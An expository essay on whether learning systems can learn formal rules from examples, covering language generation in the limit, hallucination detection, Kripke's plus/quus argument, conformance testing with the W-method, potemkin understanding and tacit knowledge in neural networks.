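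A learner that always outputs an integer larger than those it has seen can have a density of zero. Suppose $K$ is $\mathbb{Z}$ and the adversary shows 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with smaller integers shown between these jumps. A learner that always adds 1 to the largest number so far outputs only 2, 11, 101, 1,001 and so on, which make up a vanishing share of the integers.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei found a better algorithm, whose output has a lower density of at least 1/2 in the target language for every countable class. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the generator is not allowed to repeat the adversary's strings and the adversary can take half of the language for itself. A system can therefore cover half of a language, in this sense, even when no learner could be sure of identifying it.

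### How many examples, and how much memory?

None of these theorems bounds the number of examples the learner needs. For a finite list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a number that is always enough, which is one more than the size of the largest finite intersection of any group of candidates. With that many examples, the candidates that contain them all must share infinitely many strings, and all of those are safe. Identification has no such bound, even with two candidates. If one contains all strings and the other contains only strings of even length, no fixed number of even-length examples is enough to decide between them.

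The number of examples needed can be enormous even for simple rules. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of languages, illustrated here with ten symbols numbered 1 to 10. In one language, odd-numbered symbols occur at most once and even-numbered symbols occur at least once. The other language reverses these rules. Both languages are infinite, but they share only the 3,628,800 strings in which every symbol occurs exactly once. If the adversary shows all of these, the generator still has no safe output, because every remaining string is invalid in at least one of the two languages.

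For finite lists of regular languages, Arenas and colleagues show that the required number of examples can be doubly exponential in the number of languages. For context-free grammars, no program can compute a sufficient number of examples for every pair of grammars with infinite languages. To show this, they construct from any given computer program two grammars that share exactly $2^t$ strings if the program halts after $t$ steps. Computing a sufficient number would therefore reveal whether any given program halts, which is impossible. These are worst cases, and Arenas and colleagues suggest that generation could be feasible in practice if the languages models are used on have only small finite overlaps.

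A system can generate valid strings with little memory. Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, consider a generator that sees only the current example and responds with an infinite set of strings. On the half-lines, for instance, it could respond to 5 with all the integers above 5. They prove that for every countable class of infinite languages, some generator of this kind eventually produces only valid strings, as long as no example appears infinitely often.

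Limited memory reduces breadth. For a list of five languages, the best general guarantee without memory is that the generator's sets will cover at least 1/6 of the language infinitely often. Remembering the last thousand examples doesn't improve this, because the adversary can put long stretches of uninformative examples between the informative ones. If the generator can choose which examples to remember, one example raises the guarantee to 1/3, two to 1/2, and three to the whole language.

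*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how many bits the learner can store. The learner knows in advance that some automaton with at most $s$ states recognizes the language $K$. With memory polynomial in $s$ and the size of the alphabet, it can settle on a subset of $K$ that lacks only strings of at most $2s-2$ symbols. For ten states, that means strings of up to 18 symbols. Closing this gap amounts to identifying the language and takes memory exponential in $s$. The learner with less memory is right about every long string and can be wrong only about short ones, which is the reverse of what we would expect from memorization.

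### Errors that never stop

Deployed language models keep making errors, which this literature calls hallucinations. Panigrahi and colleagues allow a generator to make them forever if their long-run share of outputs stays below some rate. For every rate above 0, up to and including 1, they construct a class of languages that a generator can handle at that rate but not at any lower rate. These classes are all uncountable, and since there are only countably many finite grammars, this hierarchy doesn't arise for languages that finite grammars describe.

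Errors matter more for formal domains when the examples never cover part of the language, as is true of any collection of chess games. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) studies this case, allowing errors that never stop but become rare enough for their share of the outputs to approach zero. For example, a generator that errs only at steps that are powers of 2, starting at step 2, makes 19 errors in its first million outputs. When the adversary reveals almost nothing, the share of the language that an eventually error-free generator is known to guarantee falls towards zero, while the share for the paper's generator approaches one. A system that makes a few errors may therefore have learned much more of a language than a system that makes none.

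### Detecting errors without the rules

Suppose an evaluator has a collection of correct strings but not the rules, and wants to know whether a system ever produces invalid strings. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) formulates this problem as another version of Gold's game. The detector receives the strings of $K$ one at a time, and can check whether any particular string is in $G$, the set of strings the system can produce. After each example it must output whether $G \subseteq K$, and it succeeds if its answers are all correct from some step on.

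Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for every $K$ in a class and every $G$ if and only if the class is identifiable. If a learner can identify $K$, the detector checks more and more of the system's strings against the learner's current guess. Conversely, a learner can use a working detector to identify $K$. It treats each candidate as a system under test and names the first one that contains the sample and passes the detector. Candidates that lack part of $K$ eventually fail to contain the sample, and the detector eventually rejects candidates that contain strings outside $K$.

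The half-lines show what goes wrong. Suppose that the system can produce every integer, and that the smallest integer in the evaluator's collection is −3. If the language is $H_3$, then −4 is an error. If the language is $\mathbb{Z}$, then −4 is a correct string that hasn't come up yet. (Karbasi and colleagues also offer the multiples of $i$ as a class without a detector. That is a mistake, because the greatest common divisor identifies those languages, but it doesn't affect their theorem.)

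Labelled errors change the result. If the detector sees every string with a label saying whether it is correct, it can succeed for every countable class. It checks whether the system can produce any string labelled incorrect, which would prove that the system makes errors. Finding no such string after any finite number of examples does not rule out errors, because the first may appear later.

An evaluator who has only correct examples therefore can't treat an unfamiliar output as an error, or assume that more examples will eventually show whether it is one. They need labelled errors, an expert, or a program that applies the rules. Chess and formal proof have such programs, so researchers can test the soundness of chess models directly. The theorem still allows success in particular cases. If the evaluator has seen 0 and knows that the language is a half-line or $\mathbb{Z}$, they can be certain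 that a system producing only positive integers makes no errors.

### Does valid output show knowledge of the language?

There is a reasonable case that a system that produces only valid strings knows the language, even if it hasn't identified the rules. A system that produces new valid strings forever can't be reciting a finite list, so it must have some general way of staying inside the language. We also don't usually ask people to specify a grammar before we accept that they know a language. Requiring a method that is guaranteed to identify the language seems too strict, because nobody could then come to know a language from correct examples alone in most of the classes that Gold considered.

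The half-lines are a serious counterexample. Given the same examples, a learner that names larger integers would produce the same outputs whether the language was $H_3$, $H_{50}$ or $\mathbb{Z}$. It succeeds by using only what the candidate languages have in common. If the smallest number so far is −3, it cannot tell whether −4 is valid. We would expect someone who knew the rule to recognize invalid strings as well as avoid them, but Karbasi and colleagues' theorem shows that recognizing them can be impossible even when avoiding them is easy.

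A generator can produce valid strings without identifying the language even when an adversary chooses how each string begins. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this for every countable list of infinite languages, provided that every candidate language allows arbitrarily long completions of each beginning. Their result addresses a possible objection that the earlier learner succeeds only because it chooses which strings to produce. A chess program doesn't have that freedom, because its opponent chooses half the moves and the program can't keep to a small part of the game.

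Prompts make valid output better evidence that a system has identified the rules, because it needs a correct answer in many more situations. But it still needs only one in each. A chess program never has to castle to play legally, because a king that is allowed to castle can always move one square in the same direction. If the program never castles, its moves could all be legal without showing that it has learned when castling is legal. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask about castling directly or look at the probabilities the program assigns to moves it doesn't play.

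## Can a finite test show which rule was learned?

An evaluator who asks a chess program about castling can ask only finitely many questions, and many different rules agree with any finite set of answers. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (Ghojogh and Ghojogh, 2026) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 8. The next number is 16 if each term is double the one before, 10 if the rule is to add 2 and 4 in turn, and 7,004 if the terms come from the polynomial $1165n^3 - 6989n^2 + 12814n - 6988$. Seeing the fourth term would eliminate at least two of these rules, but infinitely many others would remain.

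This is the ordinary problem of underdetermination, which scientists face whenever they fit a law to data. A finite test can solve it if the evaluator has good reason to exclude most of the alternatives. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke presented a much more radical problem, which no test can solve.

### Plus and quus

Imagine someone who has added many pairs of numbers, all of them below 57. They now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic objects that the answer in line with their past use of the word "plus" is 5, because what they meant by it was quus:

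$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum this person has done fits quus as well as addition. If someone has added larger numbers, the sceptic can raise the threshold. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks what fact about the person makes them mean addition by "plus". Kripke lets us appeal to everything the person has ever done or thought, so the difficulty is not a lack of evidence.

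The sceptic can also challenge the answer that the person learned a procedure for adding, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic can say that "count" also had a deviant meaning, on which any heap made by combining 57 or more marbles with some others counts as 5. Describing the procedure in more detail only adds words that the sceptic can reinterpret. Because the argument applies to every word, it leads to the conclusion that there is no fact about what anyone means by anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that Kripke endorsed neither this argument nor the solution he went on to describe. He was setting out Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

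### Dispositions, simplicity and correction

Many philosophers reply that the person means addition because they are disposed to give sums. The person would have answered 125 if asked earlier, and would give the sum for other new pairs too. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) discusses Kripke's two objections. First, someone who means addition by "+" has a correct answer to give for infinitely many pairs of numbers, but their dispositions cover only finitely many, since some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, their dispositions match some function other than addition, and the reply implies that they mean this other function and compute it perfectly. A defender can appeal to what the person would do with unlimited time and no mistakes, but then has to explain what counts as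 a mistake without assuming that the person means addition.

The objection about mistakes is easy to see in a network. A network that has fixed weights and always chooses the most likely symbol has a definite output for every input it accepts, and we can find that output by running it. If it gets 1% of three-digit sums wrong, it computes a function other than addition, and it computes that function without error. To say that it adds with occasional mistakes, we need something besides its outputs to justify judging it against addition.

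Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, which needs a special clause for large numbers. Kripke answers that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about, and the sceptic denies that there is one. Horning's learner, which gave simpler grammars a higher prior probability, doesn't have this problem, because one of its candidates did produce the sample.

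Non-reductionists instead hold that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that nothing else explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* treats non-reductionism and the appeal to dispositions as the two most widely discussed attempts to supply the missing fact. Kripke thought non-reductionism left the state mysterious.

Kripke reads Wittgenstein as giving up the search for such a fact and looking instead at how people correct each other. A teacher says that a child means addition by "plus" once the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough, and takes this back if the child starts answering 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains this "sceptical solution" at length. Wright (1984) doubts that the solution works even if the sceptical argument succeeds. A common worry is that it implies a whole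 community could never be wrong about a sum.

### Kripke's argument and out-of-distribution tests

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to language models. The training data correspond to the sums of numbers below 57, and an out-of-distribution test corresponds to 68 + 57. A model that passes has extended the pattern correctly to a larger but still finite set of cases, and a quus-like function with a higher threshold fits that set equally well. They conclude that accuracy on new examples, even out-of-distribution ones, is not enough to show that a model has learned the rule. They also suspect that many tests described as out-of-distribution use examples too close to the training data to reveal much.

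They answer several of the standard replies as these would apply to networks. Training does give a model something like a disposition, because it assigns probabilities to inputs it has never seen, but the sceptic can ask what justifies the assumption that new cases follow the same distribution as the old ones. Designers can build in a bias towards the right rule, but that doesn't show that the model could learn other rules. As for communal correction, a speaker belongs to a practice that goes on correcting them, whereas a model under test faces a benchmark, which is a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. (The contrast is weaker for a model whose developers keep training it against a proof checker.)

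Learning in the limit might seem to help. A learner can settle a claim such as "every number in this endless list is positive" with at most one change of mind, by assuming that the claim is true until a counterexample turns up. Barman and colleagues reply that this takes for granted that "positive" keeps the same meaning as the list grows, and the sceptic disputes exactly that. Gold's game has the same limitation as an answer to Kripke, because the adversary's choice of a language settles from the start which answer is right. (One proposition in their appendix is wrong. It equates what a program can decide in the limit with what it can decide outright, and the set of programs that eventually halt is a counterexample. Their reply to the sceptic doesn't depend on it.)

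Barman and colleagues' advice about tests is sound, but ordinary underdetermination is enough to support it. Kripke's argument applies to people as much as to networks, so it gives no reason to trust a person's sums more than a network's. It would also apply in full to a network that had never made a mistake, and it doesn't predict that networks will do badly. Barman and colleagues take it to show that we shouldn't expect models to learn rules from finite use, yet children learn to add from finitely many sums. Their own models failed on sums longer than those in training, which showed, as Kripke's argument could not, that these networks were computing some function other than addition.

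In a formal domain, an evaluator does not have to answer the sceptic by finding a fact about the network that makes addition its target. The exact rules already determine which outputs are correct, so the evaluator only has to find out whether the network's outputs match the rules on every input.

### A finite test that is enough

Engineers who test hardware and software have the same task, which they call conformance testing. They have a specification, such as a finite automaton, and an implementation that they can run but not inspect. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain why no finite set of tests is enough by itself. If the longest test has $N$ symbols, the implementation may match the specification on inputs of up to $N$ symbols and differ on longer ones. The tester therefore has to choose a fault domain, the set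 of machines that the implementation might be.

In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently proved that a finite test is enough if the tester knows a maximum number of states for the implementation. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe their construction, the W-method. It uses two finite sets of strings, both of which include the empty string:

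- The state cover $C$ contains a string that leads to each state the specification can reach.
- The characterization set $W$ contains, for any two states that differ in which continuations they accept, a continuation that one accepts and the other rejects.

Write $\Sigma^{\le m}$ for all strings of at most $m$ symbols, and a dot for joining strings end to end. The test suite is

$$T = C \cdot \Sigma^{\le k+1} \cdot W.$$

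If an automaton has at most $k$ more states than the specification and recognizes a different language, it misclassifies at least one string in $T$. So an automaton within this limit that classifies all of $T$ correctly also correctly classifies the infinitely many strings outside $T$.

For the language of strings with an even number of 1s, the state cover can consist of the empty string, which leads to the even state, and 1, which leads to the odd state. The characterization set needs only the empty string, because the machine accepts in one state and rejects in the other. With no extra states ($k = 0$), the suite is the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. A state-merging algorithm recovered the language from these same five strings, but here it doesn't matter how the machine was produced.

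The tested machine has at most two states. It accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so its start state is accepting and a 1 takes it to a second, rejecting state. It accepts 0, so a 0 must return it to the start state. It rejects 10, so a 0 must leave it in the rejecting state. It accepts 11, so a 1 must take it from the rejecting state back to the start. These are all four transitions, and they match those of the even-count machine.

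The proof depends on the two-state limit. A three-state machine that accepts every string except those with exactly one 1 also classifies all five strings correctly, but it wrongly accepts 111.

### The cost of extra states

Allowing one extra state adds six strings to the suite, including 111. With $k$ extra states, the suite for the even-count language has $3 \cdot 2^{k+1} - 1$ strings.

| Extra states allowed | Most states the machine may have | Strings in the suite |
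|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 12 | 6,143 |
| 20 | 22 | 6,291,455 |
| 30 | 32 | 6,442,450,943 |

The number of tests grows faster with a larger alphabet. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests that the W-method produces is at most proportional to $n^2 \cdot |\Sigma|^{k+1}$, where $n$ is the number of states in the specification, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of symbols, and $k$ is the number of extra states the tested system may have. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, which is not unusual for a language model, each extra state multiplies this bound by 50,000.

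A cleverer method can't avoid exponential growth. For any string of 20 symbols, an automaton with 23 states can recognize the even-count language correctly on every input except that string. It uses 21 states to track how much of the string has appeared and the other two to keep the count once the input departs from it. Testing that exact string is the only way to detect the error. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 symbols, each with its own automaton, so a test suite that is complete for 23 states has to contain all of them. Edward Moore introduced similar machines called combination locks. They closely resemble quus, because they follow the familiar rule except on a case nobody has checked.

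Vaandrager and Melse say that testers typically can't sensibly assume an unknown program has only a few states, because each additional true-or-false variable can double the number. Large networks are an extreme case. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) describes language models as implicit Markov kernels, meaning roughly that the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the text currently in view. A model that reads up to 1,000 characters from a set of 32 could in principle be in a different state after each of about $10^{1505}$ texts. This is a valid upper bound, but a test suite based on it would include every text the model can read. The network may behave like a much smaller machine, but its outputs on a feasible number of tests can't establish that.

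Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that any extra states are close to states the tester already knows how to reach. Every state of the implementation must be reachable by a string from the state cover followed by at most $k$ more symbols. They prove that W-method suites are also complete for this class. For the even-count language with $k = 10$, the same 6,143 strings cover machines with up to 3,071 states instead of 12. But a combination lock with a long code violates the assumption, as does a network that fails only on long inputs, like the addition models of Barman and colleagues.

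Without a believable assumption of either kind, the tester can still bound the network's error rate statistically. If the network answers 10,000 randomly drawn questions correctly, its error rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. As in PAC learning, this bound holds only for questions drawn from the same distribution, so it doesn't exclude a quus-like exception elsewhere.

### Why exams work for people

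Teachers also judge understanding from a handful of questions, and they do it without counting anyone's states. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as every text that someone might put forward as a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid or invalid. Write $f^*$ for the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ for the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set is a minimal set $S \subseteq \mathcal{X}$ such that, for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$,

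$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

In other words, no person who misunderstands the concept would get every question in the set right, and the set contains no superfluous questions. This is conformance testing with human misunderstandings as the fault domain. If automata with at most two states were the only possible interpretations of the even-count language, the strings 0, 1, 10 and 11 would be a keystone set. (The right verdicts on those four already force the machine to accept the empty string.)

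On this account, exams work for people because we misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all their haikus wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake. A chess teacher knows that beginners often think a king may castle out of check, and can use one position to test whether a pupil thinks so. The teacher doesn't need to test whether the pupil thinks castling becomes illegal on move 57, because people rarely make that kind of mistake.

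An exam designed around human mistakes is a valid test of language models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Otherwise, a model may answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the concept, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding.

### Testing for potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones because they assumed that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it. They asked 7 models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, to generate an example that met constraints, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

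| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The columns differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues corrected for chance. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so they doubled the error rate to give guessing a score of 1. Classification therefore has the highest reported rate even though the models made the fewest mistakes on it.

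In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme. To measure how common such conflicts were, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked in a separate query whether the concept applied to each one. With the same correction for chance, the rate of disagreement was 0.64 for GPT-4o, which corresponds to disagreement in about a third of cases, but only 0.03 for the reasoning model o3-mini. Such disagreement is also a problem for the formal definition, because a model that changes its answer from one query to the next doesn't have the single interpretation $f$ of each concept that the definition assumes.

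*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. This seems right, and the gap is serious, because a correct definition is a keystone only if no person can give one while misunderstanding the concept. The study assumes this without testing it. The post also says that the study inflates its error rates by doubling them. But the study doubled only the classification figures, and the post's recalculation halves all three columns, so it understates the failures in generating and editing.

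Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether one correct definition is too weak a test of understanding. In a simulation, they credited a model with the concept only if it also classified several examples correctly, and then checked whether it classified ten more correctly. This improved results only modestly. Their evidence for formal domains is limited, however. Game theory has exact definitions, but the examples of psychological biases were Reddit posts labelled by behavioural scientists, and experts can reasonably disagree about such labels.

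### Newer models

That study tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its failure rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. But GPT-6 Astra's results on the ICLWorld benchmark showed that there is still a gap between stating a rule and following it.

Other tests show how much the size of the gap depends on the model and the grader. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) measured how often models in long, high-pressure conversations could recall a constraint that their own proposals violated. With a Claude Opus model as the judge, the rate was 7.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates were 42.1% and 98.7%. The ranking stayed the same, but the fivefold difference in GPT-5.4's rate makes the absolute numbers hard to trust. Formal domains largely avoid this problem because a program can do the grading.

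*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined the errors of poker-playing agents that had to estimate their chances and apply a stated decision rule. In 33.4% of the errors made by a Claude Haiku model, the agent gave plausible estimates and the correct rule but announced a decision that didn't follow from them. The share was 8.4% for a second model. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of error the knowing-doing gap, and describes models that write a correct program for a problem but make mistakes when they try to carry out its steps themselves. Running the program in an interpreter avoids these mistakes, so whether the system passes a test can depend on which tools the evaluator allows.

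Formal proofs are a particularly clear case because the same error can appear in two places. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to check proofs, some of which contained badly formed assumptions. GPT-5 noticed one of these assumptions and explained the error well, but missed the same error in another proof. All the systems in the study showed this pattern, although the particular failures are probably temporary. A person who explained the error that well would probably not need to be tested on it again, but an evaluator who skipped the second test would have credited GPT-5 with a rule it didn't apply consistently.

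## Is agreement with a rule enough for knowledge of it?

A complicated set of equations describes how cyclists move when they round a corner, but few cyclists know the equations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* uses this example to ask why we should say that speakers know the grammar of their language, rather than only that the grammar correctly describes what they say. We can ask the same about a neural network that has followed the rules of chess in every test.

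### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule accurately describes it. For Quine, a rule guides people's behaviour only if it helps cause that behaviour and they know the rule and can state it.

He imagined two English grammars, an old-fashioned one based on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen, that generate the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, and boys at another school learn it from the second. In the end they all sound alike. Both grammars fit how all the boys speak, but each guides only half of them. Both also fit how native speakers of English speak, though neither guides them.

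A formal language can also have more than one grammar. The five rules given earlier for binary strings with an even number of 1s replace E with 0E, 1O or nothing, and O with 0O or 1E. Reversing the order of the symbols in each replacement gives a different grammar for the same language, which replaces E with E0, O1 or nothing, and O with O0 or E1. The original grammar divides the string 011 into 0 and 11, and the reversed one divides it into 01 and 1. A network that classifies every string correctly agrees with both grammars.

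Quine criticized Chomsky's view that speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar. If two grammars generate the same sentences, judgments about which strings are sentences can't favour either. Quine allowed that other behaviour might, such as willingness to make certain inferences and not others, but he wanted to know what would count as evidence. He didn't think it would help to ask speakers whether the real parts of a sentence ABC are AB and C, because we don't yet understand that question ourselves.

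Chomsky replied in *Reflections on Language* (1975) that this is ordinary underdetermination, which doesn't stop physicists from thinking that one of their theories is true. Linguists can use much more evidence than judgments about strings. For example, how speakers stress a sentence may favour one way of dividing it. Chomsky also saw no reason to require that people be able to state the rules that guide them. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that this reply succeeded, but disagrees and prefers the philosopher Michael Devitt's approach. Devitt distinguishes the rules that describe what a competence produces from the rules by which a mind produces it. The difference is clear in chess, where the rulebook determines which moves are legal but not how players should find them. A network's output could therefore fit the rulebook perfectly even if its internal workings look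 nothing like the rules.

### A language with 100 sentences

Gareth Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, described the kind of evidence Quine wanted. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains Evans's example, a language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence is a predicate followed by a name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" refers to John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

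One theory of this language lists the meaning of each of the 100 sentences. Another has 21 axioms. Ten state what the names refer to, ten state what the predicates apply to, and the last states that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to what its name refers to. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so they fit the same speakers.

Evans proposed that the theories differ in what they imply about the causes of speakers' responses. Speakers tacitly know the shorter theory if they have 20 internal states, one for each name and predicate, and the states for a sentence's name and predicate together explain their response to it. Each state therefore helps explain their responses to ten sentences. Speakers who match only the list have 100 separate states, one for each sentence. We can tell the two kinds of speaker apart by how they learn and what they forget.

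| | 100 separate dispositions | 20 components |
|---|---|---|
| Response to Fa after learning only Fb and Ga | Doesn't understand it | Understands it |
| Sentences needed to learn the whole language | 100 | Possibly as few as 10, if they include every name and predicate |
| Effect of losing one state | One sentence is lost | Ten sentences that share a word are lost |

If ten of the 100 separate dispositions failed at random, the chance that they would be exactly the ten sentences that share some word is about 1 in 870 billion. So if a speaker suddenly lost all the sentences containing "a" and no others, that would be strong evidence for components. It wouldn't be conclusive, because real damage isn't random. A brain might store the ten sentences separately but so close together that one injury could destroy them all.

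Tacit knowledge in this sense is much less than belief. Evans compared a rat that avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. The person can use this belief to warn their family or to get rid of an enemy, but the rat only avoids the food. Similarly, a speaker's tacit knowledge of what "a" refers to is used only to understand sentences that contain "a". Wright suspects that this comparison counts decisively against treating the axioms as things speakers believe. The comparison probably also applies to a chess network that has some internal record of where the pieces are but uses it only to predict the next move.

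Wright raises several objections to Evans's own account. First, we could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that a single state is involved in understanding all the sentences that contain "a". Evidence about learning and forgetting would support this combination just as well as the shorter theory. Second, the theory has 21 axioms, but Evans describes only 20 states. He describes no state for the rule for combining a name with a predicate, though the other states presuppose that rule. Third, the definitions are circular, because Evans explains knowing a name in terms of knowing predicates, and vice versa.

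These are good objections to Evans's theory of meaning, but they are weaker against the idea that one cause may lie behind many correct answers. Wright's alternative keeps that idea in a looser form. To explain how pigeons find their way home, we could write a program that would do the same and then ask how the birds embody it. The parts of the program wouldn't have to match states of the bird one to one. Wright admits that philosophers still need to explain what it means for a system to embody information.

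### Davies's conditions for networks

Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into an account that could apply to neural networks, and then argued in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990) that typical networks don't satisfy it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out his three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
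- Causal systematicity: when several transitions from input to output share a pattern, a single component of the system helps to bring about all of them.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs that fit the pattern share some property inside the system, and this property is what engages the component.

Budding illustrates the difference between conforming to facts and tacitly knowing them with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network has memorized each sentence separately, it merely conforms to the facts. If one component is responsible for every correct answer about the Eiffel Tower, however the question is worded, the network tacitly knows where the tower is. This also offers an answer to Quine, because changing the shared component should change all of those answers together, while changing one memorized answer should leave the others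 unchanged.

Davies thought networks fail the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing guarantees that they engage the same component.

Budding replies that an identical property isn't necessary. Language models turn words into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are similar for words with similar meanings, and she argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same process. Her main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited the language model GPT-J so that it placed landmarks in the wrong city. An edit usually carried over to rewordings of the same fact and left most other facts unchanged. Budding calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits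 failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts, and a later study by Hase and colleagues found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so the original experiment may not have located the component responsible.

Budding may have conceded too much to Davies about single words. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the first layer gives "coffee" the same embedding wherever it occurs, and context affects it only in later layers. So the inputs containing "coffee" do share an identical property at the start.

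Similar embeddings help less with exact rules. The strings 0110 and 0111 differ in one symbol but lead to different states of the two-state machine, while 0110 and 0000000 lead to the same one. To satisfy Davies's conditions here, a network has to compute a property that strings leading to the same state share, and that the symbols don't have by themselves. It also has to compute this property accurately, because a small difference that doesn't matter for rewordings of a fact could make the verdict wrong.

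### Understanding in fragments

Davies's second condition applies to one pattern at a time, so whether a network satisfies it depends on how broadly we describe the rule. In chess, each side can castle with either rook, and the rulebook sets the same conditions for all four moves. A network with a separate, perfectly working mechanism for each move would tacitly know four narrow rules but not the general one. We couldn't tell this from its moves, but we might find out by training a similar network on games in which Black never castles queenside and testing whether it generalizes to that move.

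Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks that real networks' understanding is often divided in roughly this way. On this account, a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of that thing, the model tracks the property without memorizing it, stable links connect the model's terms to the thing, and the system can use the model to derive predictions. This kind of understanding comes in degrees. Tycho Brahe could predict the positions of planets from his tables, Kepler could derive them from ellipses, and Newton could derive the ellipses from a law of force.

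Freeborn separates understanding from memorization by measuring compression. Write $L(H)$ for the length of a hypothesis in bits, $L(D \mid H)$ for the number of bits needed to specify the data once we have the hypothesis, and $L(D)$ for the length of the data listed in full. The hypothesis compresses the data if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

For example, listing whether each binary string of up to 20 symbols belongs to the even-count language takes 2,097,151 bits, one for each string. The two-state machine takes six bits, one for each of its four transitions and one for each state's verdict, plus a fixed number of bits to describe how such machines work. Allowing strings of 21 symbols roughly doubles the length of the list but doesn't change the machine.

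A network can compress its training data without understanding it, because the regularity it uses may be an accident of the sample. If every even-count string in the training data happened to end in 0 and the rest ended in 1, a network could compress the data well by looking only at the last symbol. Freeborn therefore requires that the regularities persist in new data from the same source.

According to Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", networks often meet this standard, but only in pieces, each of which works over a limited range. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the domain, and their successes don't come from a few general principles. This would explain how the same system can solve a hard problem and then fail on an easy one. It also suggests that "Does the network know the rules of chess?" may have no single answer, since a network might have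 a general mechanism for how bishops move and a patchwork of narrower ones for castling.

### Having a capability

Engineers and regulators usually ask what a model can do, which requires no theory of its internal causes. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) analyse claims about capability as conditionals. Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". The condition about trying matters because a model that does something else may still be able to do the task.

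Training on human games, for example, rewards a chess network for predicting what a person would play. In a game between beginners, the best prediction may be a terrible move, and a network that predicts it has done what it was trained to do. But if the training games contain no illegal moves, an illegal move is a bad prediction as well as bad chess.

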